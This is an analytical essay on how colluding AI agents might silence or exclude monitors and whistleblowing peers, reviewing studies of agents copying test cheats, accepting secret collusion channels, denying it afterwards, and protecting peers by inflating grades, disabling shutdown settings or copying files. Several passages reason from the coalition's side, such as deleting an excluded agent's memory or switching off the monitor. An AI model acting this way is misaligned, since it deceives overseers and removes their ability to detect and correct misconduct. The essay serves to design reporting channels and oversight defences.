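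Warnings from honest agents worked better. When one of six teammates had cheated and the file didn't mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. After one honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings worked less well if the file already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent if the file had no mark. When an honest agent put a note above its own code instead of in the chat, it made almost no difference.

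These results give A, B and C a reason to silence E, the dissenting agent, even though E never contacts the supervisor. In Vaid's experiment, preventing a single warning would have gained the cheater 49 more imitators among 80 agents. Exclusion can therefore help recruitment, because colleagues are easier to win over once nobody is objecting. The coalition could also get its false results accepted before E notices them. E's warning would then be less effective, and the coalition would have less reason to exclude E.

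Claude Opus 5.5 resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When a peer's example has no effect

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) found almost the opposite with a similar task. Agents had to repair real faults in seven software projects, each with a test that no correct repair could pass, and the rules forbade editing the tests. In some runs, the agent received a message that a peer had edited the test and that either nobody had punished the peer or someone had blocked and reversed the change. None of the three models edited a protected test in any of the 104 usable runs with such a message.

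False authority had more effect than a peer's example. When a forged message said that a human had authorised the edit, GPT-5.6 Sol made the edit in two of the seven runs where it had a full set of editing tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash made it once, under different instructions, and reversed it on the next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 never made it. These differences are uncertain because there were only three edits in 52 runs, but they suggest that A might persuade D more easily by posing as the supervisor than by pointing to what B and C have done.

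Differences in design could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Vaid's agents could read working code for the cheat, which may be more tempting than only learning that a peer had cheated, as Zhang's agents did. Zhang also counted only edits to the protected test, whereas Vaid's definition of cheating included code written to satisfy a particular test input. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because accepted cheats influenced every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

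Zhang's agents could also refer the problem to a human under both versions of their instructions, but whether they did depended heavily on the version. One set strict limits but didn't say what to do if the task was impossible. The other told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. The table adds up Zhang's counts for all conditions.

| Model | Escalated under strict limits | Escalated when told to stop |
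|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 of 53 runs | 6 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 of 37 | 0 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 53 | 0 of 14 |

An instruction meant to prevent cheating made agents much quieter. An agent that stops work without telling anyone has done nothing wrong, but it poses no danger to A, B and C.

Zhang also ran teams of three agents with a shared message board. Agents usually checked a peer's claim against the files before acting on it. Teams that mixed the three models found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol. The mixed teams escalated 23 times and the Sol teams ten times, but all ten of the Sol teams' reports came from one run and concerned a broken tool.

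### Invitations to collude

A coalition may also recruit openly. Colosseum gave some agents a private channel, but in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents refuse one. Their agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that the cards match a target, and only the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

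The researchers offered an agent one of two tools, a secret channel or secret strategic hints, and told it that the advantage was unfair to the others. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused.

In their explanations, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both often acknowledged that the tools were unfair, but GPT-4.1 accepted them for the strategic benefit, while Claude refused on grounds of fairness. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 percent of the time, although it still always accepted the channel. In a separate sample without that instruction, all 18 of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned fairness.

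Even the refusals depended on the wording of the offer. The table shows acceptance of the channel first and the hints second.

| Model | Offer calls the tool unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% |

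Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools under neutral wording. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer, which is debatable because an agent that accepts a private channel without being told it is unfair may only want to work well with a partner. But the motive hardly matters to the coalition. A would do better to suggest a side chat about reviews than to propose a conspiracy, and D might accept in good faith. Asking D about it later might not help, since some of the newer models denied having accepted the tools when only their public report was visible.

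Four small models played the games with the tools, which changed how they treated their partners. In Liar's Bar, the secret channel cut the colluders' rate of challenging other players from 98 to 31 percent, and their average score tripled. About three-quarters of the messages contained a promise not to challenge, much as A, B and C agree to vouch for one another. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river or freezing others. The colluders may have kept these players frozen, which would be a form of exclusion, although none of the outsiders was a monitor.

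Invitations carry a risk for the coalition. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97 percent of the hints it accepted. Claude always declined, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. Refusals had no consequences in the game. In the payment-software group, however, if D refused an invitation from A, D would know what A was planning and could report it. A failed invitation can therefore give the coalition a reason to exclude an agent that posed no threat before.

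### Whether agents report what they notice

An honest agent threatens the coalition only if it speaks up. Tests of whether models do so began in 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude 4 model might contact the authorities if it saw evidence of wrongdoing and had instructions to take initiative. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, describes SnitchBench, which Theo Browne built to test other models for the same behaviour, and concludes that it was less unusual than people had assumed. But the prompts in these tests encouraged intervention, so the results provide little evidence of what an agent does when nobody has raised the subject.

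*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary situation, in which an assistant doing a simple task for its user, such as checking a reservation, found a message to another AI in its source. The harmful messages were requests such as cancelling the reservation and hiding the change. Without any instruction about reporting, the assistants mentioned a readable harmful message in 36 of 128 sessions, and only 16 of those reports made clear that the message was for another AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 29 of the 36 reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol made none.

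The researchers then added one sentence asking the assistant to tell the user about messages addressed to other AI agents. With this instruction, assistants identified the other AI as the recipient in 127 of 128 sessions. When a simple letter-substitution code disguised the harmful messages, the instruction raised the number of such sessions from 0 to 70 of 128.

Some assistants understood the harmful request and still didn't tell their users about it. Checks of the records confirmed this in 11 sessions with readable messages and no reporting instruction. One Gemini assistant wrote in its private notes that it would not comply with a request to publish a file name, then gave the user the correct answer without mentioning the request. D might similarly refuse to copy A's false results without thinking to mention them. But unlike D, these assistants had no colleagues to protect and faced no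 group pressure.

Agents that are more willing to report can also make more false reports. Guey and colleagues included 128 sessions that had the reporting instruction but no hidden message, and their scoring rules still detected 11 reports of one. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that whistleblowing by its models could misfire if users give them incomplete or misleading information. D would make this mistake if it reported A for skipping a test that the supervisor had told A to skip. The coalition could then truthfully tell the others that D had accused an innocent colleague.

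### Protecting a cooperative colleague

Agents may stay silent or lie to protect another agent. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicates work by Potter and colleagues, who gave an agent a task that could lead to another agent's shutdown. In one version, the agent graded the other agent's work, and a failing grade meant that the company would retire that other agent. Some agents inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown setting or copied the other agent's files to a different server.

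The replication tested five models and found the same tendency. The tendency was stronger when the two agents had a record of working well together, though the samples were too small to show by how much. When the researchers tested four models with a human employee who would lose their job in place of the other agent, the results did not differ significantly, so the agents didn't seem especially loyal to other AI systems. Of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed this misconduct, 99 percent contained reasoning that acknowledged the conflict with the model's instructions and justified going ahead.

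A coalition could benefit from this loyalty without planning to. If A has helped the monitor for months, the monitor may grade A's work too generously once a bad report would get A shut down. The coalition would then have captured the monitor just by being good colleagues. The same loyalty could protect a monitor that has helped everyone, because other agents might refuse to vote to remove it. The replication tested neither possibility.

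### How many honest agents would be left

In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, over 90 percent of the agents active on the unsanctioned board during the attack joined the attack, according to METR, though at least one declined. Even with participation that high, a coalition could still have an agent to exclude, since the few that don't join might include one that reports the others.

Suppose each of the six ordinary agents outside the coalition stays honest with probability h, and an honest agent reports with probability r. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports is

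1 − (1 − hr)⁶.

Vaid's results suggest that h is 6 percent after an accepted cheat and 56 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour whose code has no mark. Guey and colleagues' results for readable harmful messages give an r of 28 percent without a reporting instruction and 99 percent with one.

| Agents that stay honest | At least one reports, no instruction | At least one reports, with instruction |
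|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 31% |
| 56% | 64% | 99% |

These figures come from different tasks and models, so they are only an illustration. In the earlier cartel example, exclusion was worth considering once the chance of a report exceeded 10 percent a round. If the chances in this table also applied to each round, the coalition could leave the six alone in the worst case but would have reason to consider excluding them in the other three.

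The independence assumption is also doubtful, because agents that run on the same model tend to behave alike. Six agents that behaved as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments would all stay honest, while six that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna might all copy A. A group built on one model is therefore likely to contain either several honest agents or none, and a company that mixes models has a better chance of having at least one honest agent.

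An agent's role may matter as much as its model. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer that caught nearly every cheat ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents that often cheated after seeing others' cheats. An agent assigned to check others may thus stay honest where the same model would cheat as a worker. The reviewer had no history with the cheaters and nothing to gain from passing their code, so it faced less temptation than a monitor that has worked beside A for months. Still, the result suggests that A, B and C would find the monitor harder to win over than their fellow workers, so it is the agent they would most likely need to exclude.

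## Whether defectors and outsiders break the coalition anyway

There is a strong case against the argument's fourth premise, that nobody outside the group notices the exclusion or reverses it. Collusion usually depends on every member keeping quiet, so a single defector can end it, and an agent that the coalition excludes may become a witness. If collusion is that fragile, A, B and C gain little by excluding the monitor.

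### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

The fullest version of this case comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Drexler restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It answers the worry that people could never use some highly capable AI systems to check others, because the systems would all collude to deceive them. The argument has four steps:

1. Collusion depends on circumstances. It is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do.
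2. Designers can create the opposite circumstances. They can use many different systems, restrict communication, and arrange the work so that collusion fails unless every system joins in.
3. Designers have good reasons to do this anyway. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes.
4. People can therefore get trustworthy answers from a set of systems, even if they trust none of them individually.

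Much of the protection against collusion comes from critics, which Drexler describes as varied auditors and testers, "any one of which might disrupt deceptive collusion". If ten critics examine a false answer and each has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

Some opponents of this view reply that very capable systems would cooperate because they all gain by it, even if their goals differ. Two systems that want the same resources may each prefer an even chance of getting them over being shut down. The forum post *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* outlines a related argument that systems think more alike as their reasoning improves, since poor reasoners make different mistakes, and that this could help them coordinate. The post treats this argument as plausible but unnecessary for its conclusion.

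These replies don't make collusion inevitable, because a system that expects people to spare it and shut down the others has a reason to expose the other systems. Copies of one model are a more serious problem for Drexler's argument. If the ten critics were copies that always acted alike, the chance of exposure would be 30 percent instead of 97, so designers should count them as one critic.

Drexler's argument requires only that some workable design can resist collusion, so one design's failure doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, it offers little reassurance about a group that nobody designed to resist collusion.

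Drexler's argument also assumes that the critics stay in the process and that somebody hears them. This is reasonable for the systems he has in mind, because their designers decide which systems communicate, and humans choose among the proposals. A, B and C have more freedom than those systems. If they can exclude D (the whistleblowing agent), E (the dissenting agent) and the monitor, they weaken several of Drexler's safeguards at once.

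| Collusion is harder if | Payment-software group | After the coalition excludes the monitor, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents must take part | Ten agents | Seven agents |
| One defector can ruin it | The monitor, D or E could | All three are gone |
| The agents differ | The monitor has a different job | All seven do the same kind of work |
| Communication is restricted | Agents can talk freely, but the monitor reads the board | Agents can talk freely, and no monitor reads the board |
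| Agents meet once and can't see one another's actions | They work together daily | No change |
| Agents don't know one another's situation | They know who might object | They also know what happens to objectors |

If a coalition could reduce the ten critics to three, the chance of exposure would fall from 97 to about 66 percent. Drexler's argument therefore holds only if the systems have no control over which critics remain, which means a version of the third premise must be false.

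### How fragile collusion is among AI agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether collusion between language-model agents ends when its reward stops or when a new agent replaces one of the colluders. Pairs of agents checked each other's work on short computer programs. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of how the partner had done it. That record never fit into the 200-character messages the agents could send, so they were allowed only to reject the work. But agents earned points for judging the work correctly, and the work was usually sound, so accepting it earned more points.

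Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted from it several times, changing one thing each time. This produced 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs.

| Result | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs still colluded after learning that rewards had stopped | 56% of episodes | 100% | 97% |
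| Without rewards, the remaining colluder accepted a newcomer's work | 73% of verdicts | 99% | 56% |
| Without rewards, the newcomer accepted the colluder's work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With rewards, the colluder and newcomer were colluding within five episodes | 50% of runs | 100% | 87% |
| With rewards, two new agents were colluding within five episodes | 13% | 100% | 27% |

These results give Drexler only partial support. One honest newcomer was enough to stop the pair from colluding, but only while there was no reward. When the reward continued, the newcomer often gave in, even when it ran on a different model. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs with mixed models. Variety among agents may therefore protect a group less than Drexler expects if all the agents have the same incentive to collude.

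Drexler's advice to give systems no memory of earlier rounds worked better. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories and stopped the reward, collusion ended in every history. Erasing only part of the memory usually failed to end it.

The agents in this study were breaking a rule they couldn't follow, which is a mild form of collusion. When Cahyono let them send complete records and planted faulty work, the former colluders rejected it in 133 of 135 cases. If A, B and C fake test results because the test system is too slow for their targets, a faster system might end the faking without a defector. The study doesn't show what a colluder would do to an honest newcomer that could report the collusion, because the newcomer had nobody to tell and the colluder couldn't remove it.

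Coalitions also look fragile because AI agents often fail to punish defectors. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied simulated markets while they were running, made one agent cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's prices in the two versions. Simple learning programs responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, which made cheating unprofitable. But of nine language-model agents given instructions and no special training for the game, only one punished the price-cutter.

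Without punishment, a member can leave such a group safely, but it may have nothing to report. Tran and Yu found that many of the high prices came from fixed habits, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers in the currency used, so there was no agreement for a defector to reveal. A, B and C are more vulnerable to a witness because they have exchanged promises.

### Immunity and rewards for reporting

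Governments try to create defectors through leniency, reducing or cancelling the punishment of a cartel member that reports the others. Idowu and colleagues cite a European cartel of truck manufacturers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received smaller reductions that depended partly on how early they cooperated. Some governments also pay people who report.

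Suppose each member of a cartel gains 30 by staying in it but has a 20 percent chance of being fined 100. A member that reports the cartel receives immunity and a reward of 20, but the other members may then refuse to work with it, which would reduce its income by 15.

| Choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 30 − 0.2 × 100 | 10 |
| Report, and the others still cooperate | 20 | 20 |
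| Report, and the others refuse to cooperate | 20 − 15 | 5 |

The reward makes reporting the better choice until the others retaliate. A threat of exclusion can therefore protect a cartel even if the authorities offer immunity. To overcome the threat, the reward would have to exceed 25, or the authorities would have to hide who reported.

A member may also report despite the threat of retaliation if it fears that another member will report. If the total chance of a fine rises from 20 to 30 percent because a partner may report, silence is worth 30 − 30 = 0, and reporting is worth 5 even with retaliation. Leniency schemes usually favour the first member to report so that each member has to worry that another will report first.

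### Laboratory tests of leniency and rewards

Authorities can't count the cartels they never discover, so economists have studied these schemes in laboratories. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003), in *Blowing the Whistle*, placed 156 people in groups of three. Each person chose a price from 91 to 100, and whoever chose the lowest earned that price minus 90, shared if there was a tie. If all three agreed to form a cartel, they could chat for ten minutes before choosing. They then saw one another's prices, and each could report the cartel.

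Under the standard rules, a report cost every member 10 percent of its revenue. Under leniency, a lone reporter paid nothing, and when several members reported, each paid a reduced fine. In a third version, reporters also shared the fines collected from members who hadn't reported. A fourth version didn't allow cartels.

| Rules | Groups that formed a cartel | Cartels that a member reported | Average lowest price |
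|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 96.58 |
| Leniency | 8 of 16 | 5 of 7 | 93.73 |
| Leniency and reward | 9 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 95.67 |
| No cartels possible | None | None | 92.25 |

Leniency lowered prices significantly compared with the standard rules, but the differences in how many cartels formed were small enough to be chance. The figures for reports and prices exclude one leniency group because a member broke the chat rules. Rewards did worse than theory predicted. Apesteguia and colleagues suspect that some people formed cartels to betray their partners and collect the reward.

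Members reported every cartel in which someone undercut the price of 100. Where everyone charged 100, they reported none of four cartels under the standard rules, one of three under leniency and two of four with rewards. Most reports therefore followed undercutting. Each group played only once, so nobody could retaliate against a reporter later.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, ran a repeated version with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of participants chose prices from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. Each pair had an 85 percent chance of staying together for another round. A pair that discussed prices had a 10 percent chance per round of being caught and fined 200 points each, except in a version without any law against cartels.

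Participants could report secretly while choosing their price, or openly after seeing their partner's price. A reporter paid the full fine in one version and nothing in the leniency version. In the reward version, a lone reporter also received the partner's fine of 200.

| Measure | No law | Fine only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported in the round when the pair first discussed prices | Not possible | 14% | 76% | 98% |
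| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Rewards made collusion nearly impossible. Participants reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first round, and only one cartel lasted. Leniency also reduced the number of cartels, but those that formed were more stable than cartels formed without any law, and average prices hardly changed.

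Retaliation helps explain that stability. Under leniency, people who undercut a partner after a period of successful collusion earned an average of 119 points in later rounds, compared with 160 under the fine-only rules. Most of those under leniency also reported, and pairs seldom trusted each other again. Expecting this loss may have kept other cartels together, as the loss of 15 does in the numerical example.

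The power to report can even help a cartel discipline its members. Under the fine-only rules, participants reported a partner who had cheated them in 29 percent of cases, although they then had to pay the fine themselves. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, average cartel prices in Rome fell from 5.03 to 3.55. A could likewise threaten to report B to the monitor if B stops vouching for A's changes.

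In another version, participants met a new partner every round, so they gained nothing by discouraging the old one from cheating again. They still reported cheats 32 percent of the time. People will evidently accept a loss to punish someone who has wronged them, and an excluded person may become a determined witness for that reason. It is unclear whether an AI agent would react the same way.

Both experiments provide good evidence that rewards and immunity can turn cartel members against one another, but much less evidence about exclusion. Every report led to a fine, so nobody had to prove anything, and the other members couldn't stop a report or discredit it. Like Drexler's critics, the reporters were certain to be heard. They were also all cartel members, whereas a monitor or D would be reporting on a coalition it never joined.

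### Proposals for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues propose leniency for AI agents in which the first agent to report keeps its rewards and escapes sanctions, while later or incomplete reports earn less. They also propose three kinds of "whistleblower agent":

- A peer has an ordinary job but earns a bounty for reporting others, provided that a person or an automated overseer confirms the report.
- A shadow agent, which is a monitor in the terms used here, watches the others without competing with them and earns rewards only for detecting collusion.
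- An adversarial agent disturbs the group's conditions to see whether suspicious coordination continues.

One scheme they describe insures defectors against retaliation. Under Banerjee's "two stage price drop rule", an authority promises to make up the first price-cutter's lost income, but only if the other agents respond by cutting their prices. In theory the promise makes every agent want to defect first, so the authority never has to pay. In the numerical example, a promise to cover the loss of 15 would make reporting worth 20 again. D's insurance might be a guarantee that other agents will review its changes if A refuses.

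Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might abuse reporting schemes by taking turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. No pair in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment did this, but those participants could discuss only prices, while AI agents can often discuss anything. A reward smaller than the partner's penalty would remove the incentive. If the reporter receives 20 and its partner pays 100, the pair loses 80 each time.

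Proof is another difficulty. A human whistleblower can hand over emails, but Idowu and colleagues point out that an AI agent may offer only a summary or an estimate of how likely collusion is. D would have a stronger case if it attached the release system's record showing that nobody had run A's tests.

No experiment appears to have tested leniency or bounties with AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns penalties and monitoring. Cahyono cites a study in which agents colluded less when they stood to lose a deposit if caught. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, an auditor that exposed private messages greatly reduced the coalition's advantage. Neither result shows whether an agent would report its partners in return for immunity.

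Cahyono's own results suggest that leniency might not work, because it depends on agents responding to the threat of punishment. When Cahyono took 10 points from agents each time they broke the rule, without saying why, the three models colluded in 66, 100 and 98 percent of episodes, compared with 83, 100 and 100 percent without the penalty. The penalty only cancelled the points for correctly accepting sound work, so a larger one might have reduced collusion more. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19 percent, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80 percent of episodes.

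A bounty may therefore matter less to such agents than a clear instruction to report. In Guey and colleagues' study, described in the previous section, one added sentence led assistants to disclose almost every hidden message they could read.

### When exclusion backfires

The threat of exclusion can keep an accomplice quiet, but once it has been expelled it no longer has that reason to stay silent. In the numerical example, a member still inside the cartel does better by 5 if it says nothing. If the others expel it first, it loses the gain of 30 and their cooperation. Silence then leaves it with only the risk of a fine, worth −20, while reporting still earns 20, so reporting is better by 40.

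Excluding a monitor doesn't change its motive to report the coalition, because it would have done so anyway. Exclusion can only reduce what the monitor can reveal, unless it gives the monitor something new to report or alerts the supervisor.

An excluded agent can be an effective witness only if it wants to report, has evidence and can reach someone. Suppose agent C has a 5 percent chance of reporting agents A and B while it belongs to their coalition. After they expel it, it has an 80 percent chance of wanting to report, a 50 percent chance of still having its records and a 50 percent chance of reaching the supervisor. If these chances are independent, the risk to A and B rises from 5 percent to 20 percent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If C had only a 10 percent chance of reaching the supervisor, the risk would be 4 percent, and expelling C would have made A and B slightly safer.

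Given the same chances of keeping records and reaching the supervisor, a monitor with a 95 percent chance of reporting while in place would have about a 24 percent chance after exclusion. Expelling an accomplice is therefore more dangerous to the coalition than expelling a monitor, although the monitor looks like the greater threat.

How much an excluded agent knows depends largely on when the coalition excludes it. C has seen the private messages in which A and B agreed to fake the results. E knows which untested change it refused to vouch for. If A, B and C cut the monitor off before it has examined any test logs, the monitor may know only that they refused to show it the logs. A coalition that expects an honest agent to discover something therefore has a reason to exclude it before anyone has grounds for suspicion.

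Unlike a dismissed employee, an excluded AI agent may lose everything it knew. Its knowledge may exist only in its conversation history and memory files, which another agent with the right permissions could delete. Operators can also destroy this evidence by accident. The full memory wipe that ended collusion in Cahyono's experiment would erase what the agents knew about it, so the supervisor should copy the records before resetting any agent. If the company keeps its own copy of the test logs, it can use them to expose A, B and C even after the monitor has gone.

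Whether an excluded agent can reach anyone depends on how the coalition excludes it. Expulsion may stop it from running, but under the other three forms a monitor can still send its evening report. A blocked monitor can also report that the other agents refused to answer its questions.

Blocking is therefore the form of exclusion most likely to backfire when the monitor can report directly to the supervisor. Switching the monitor off is safer for the coalition if it can also delete the monitor's records, but then the supervisor stops receiving the evening report. If the supervisor treats this as a technical fault and starts a new monitor without asking who switched off the old one, the coalition gets at least a day without a monitor and may be able to repeat this.

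## Reporting channels that protect the agent that reports

Agent D has noticed A's false test results and could complain on the message board, but A, B and C read the board and would immediately know who had complained. A reporting channel gives D a separate route to somebody who has the power to act, and the recipient must use that power. If D's peers may punish it for reporting, the coalition must not control the route, because its members could delete or delay the report. The channel must also conceal who reported, and somebody must check the reports, because A can send false ones.

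Human whistleblowers often have good reason to conceal their identity. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation was a deterrent in more than 40 percent of cases. The sample includes only people who reported, so it can't show how many others stayed silent out of fear. AI agents may not fear retaliation, but concealing the reporting agent's identity would still make it harder for a coalition to work out which agent to exclude.

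### A mechanism for machine whistleblowing

Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a mechanism that addresses most of these needs, though they report no test of it. It has six steps:

1. The designers divide all communication channels into interaction channels, for ordinary work, and reporting channels. No channel is both. They authorise some of the reporting channels for whistleblowing.
2. When an agent discloses something, the system records which agent acted, what it did, when and in what context. It also records the evidence, the agent's claim, the information it disclosed, the channel it used and whom the disclosure concerns.
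3. The system works out which rules the disclosure broke. A disclosure is a candidate for protection if it broke a duty of secrecy, went through an authorised channel and concerns the producer, meaning the organisation that made or deployed the agent.
4. The system screens each candidate. The agent must have had privileged access to the information and must allege non-trivial wrongdoing. Its claim must be coherent, and highly reliable evidence must not contradict it. The agent must also have chosen a permitted level of recipient.
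5. The system seals the report by replacing the agent's name with a pseudonym. A protected vault stores the link between the two. Only designated investigators can open the vault, and the system logs each time they do.
6. The system opens an investigation, limits who can see the disclosed information and sends the report to its recipient.

Reports can go to the organisation's own compliance team (level 0), an independent auditor (level 1) or a regulator (level 2). An agent has to start at level 0 unless the matter is urgent, but a report can move up if level 0 fails to act within set limits. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of software that asks website visitors for consent to data collection. If it found that the site was ignoring their choices, it would first inform the producer, then an auditor, and finally the users and regulators. The fixed order is meant to prevent "random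 snitching", such as an agent emailing an authority on its own initiative.

The ladder has a gap when level 0 ignores a report that isn't urgent. If D then writes directly to the auditor, the screening rule, read literally, rejects that second report. Only the original report can be escalated, so a working ladder would need someone other than the compliance team to escalate it.

Screening can also reject an honest agent's report. If the system treats the test results that A recorded as highly reliable evidence, D's true report fails because it contradicts them. If a disclosure broke a duty of secrecy and failed screening, it counts as unauthorised, and the system can punish the agent that made it. The screener should therefore compare D's claim with records that the coalition can't alter, such as the release system's log. The screener also learns D's name, because reports are sealed only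 after they pass. Sealing every report on arrival would avoid this if the vault could confirm that the sender had access to the information.

### Adapting the mechanism to reports on other agents

The mechanism protects only reports on the producer, and Slavkovik and colleagues consider reporting on other agents perhaps the hardest case to argue. If D's report on A broke a duty of secrecy, the unchanged mechanism would treat it as an unauthorised disclosure and could punish D, even though D had used an authorised channel. If the report broke no such duty, the mechanism would neither punish D nor conceal D's name.

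Protection would therefore have to cover any report on another agent, even one that breaks no duty of secrecy. For example, D is allowed to tell the supervisor about a skipped test, but still needs to be hidden from A.

The ladder works better for reports on peers than for reports on an agent's producer, where level 0 belongs to the accused organisation. When D reports A, the company is the victim, so the supervisor is a sensible first recipient, provided that no coalition member handles the supervisor's messages.

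Screening would also have to allow for the fact that D may not be able to know all of A's instructions. D could report that a change went out without a test run and leave the supervisor to find out whether anyone had authorised it.

Finally, the mechanism would have to protect D from agents that never see the report. Sealing hides D's name in the case file, but A may be able to identify D from what the supervisor does next.

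### How an inquiry can expose the reporter

If the supervisor questions A only after receiving a report, the questioning reveals that A has been reported. If D was the only agent that saw the offence, it also reveals that D made the report.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem as a game between a principal, a potential offender and a potential whistleblower. The offender can credibly threaten to retaliate if the principal intervenes. When interventions depend more closely on reports, the offender can infer more from them about whether the whistleblower reported, and can target its threats better. A principal who responds too readily to reports can therefore deter the whistleblower from reporting at all.

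The supervisor can weaken the link by sometimes opening an inquiry when nobody has reported anything. Let r be the share of days with a report, x the chance of an inquiry after a report and y the chance of an inquiry after silence. The chance that an inquiry followed a report is

rx / (rx + (1 − r)y).

Suppose D reports on 10 percent of days. If only reports trigger inquiries, an inquiry shows for certain that D reported. If inquiries follow 80 percent of reports and 20 percent of days without a report, the chance that D reported before a given inquiry falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent.

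The drawback is that two of the ten reports D sends in 100 days lead to no inquiry, while the supervisor opens 18 inquiries on the 90 days without a report. That makes 26 inquiries instead of ten. The table compares this policy with others.

| Inquiry after a report | Inquiry after silence | Chance that an inquiry followed a report | Reports missed in 100 days | Inquiries without a report in 100 days |
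|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 5% | 69% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 0 | 18 |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2 | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 5 | 45 |

Most of the concealment comes from the extra inquiries. Ignoring two reports in ten lowers the chance only from 36 to 31 percent, so a supervisor would usually do better to follow up every report. The advantage of ignoring some is that a day without an inquiry no longer proves to A that D kept quiet, which makes it harder for A to check that its threats are working.

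The extra inquiries may also uncover offences that nobody reported. If an inquiry takes almost no effort, such as looking up whether a test ran, the supervisor can check every change, so no check will point to D. Concealment matters more for misconduct that takes a lot of work to investigate.

Random inquiries also make threats less effective. Suppose A threatens to retaliate against D after every inquiry. D gains 5 from reporting, values an inquiry at 10 and would lose 16 from retaliation. If only reports trigger inquiries, reporting is worth 5 + 10 − 16 = −1, so D stays silent. Under the 80 and 20 percent policy, a report raises the chance of an inquiry by only 60 percentage points, so reporting is worth 5 + 0.6 × (10 − 16) = 1.4. A must also either punish D for some inquiries that D didn't cause or fail to carry out its threat.

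Without the gain of 5, D would stay silent under both policies, because random inquiries reduce the benefit of a report as much as they reduce its risk. For an AI agent, a clear instruction to report might serve the same purpose as this gain, without the rewards discussed in the previous section.

Random inquiries protect an agent better if it reports only occasionally, because repeated reports make it easier to identify. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that D reports every offence it sees and a 90 percent chance that it reports none. Under the same policy, each inquiry that follows an offence D saw quadruples the odds that D is reporting. A's suspicion rises to 31 percent after one inquiry, 64 percent after two and 88 percent after three. Random inquiries do little to protect the monitor, since the whole group knows that it reports every evening.

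### A test with garment workers

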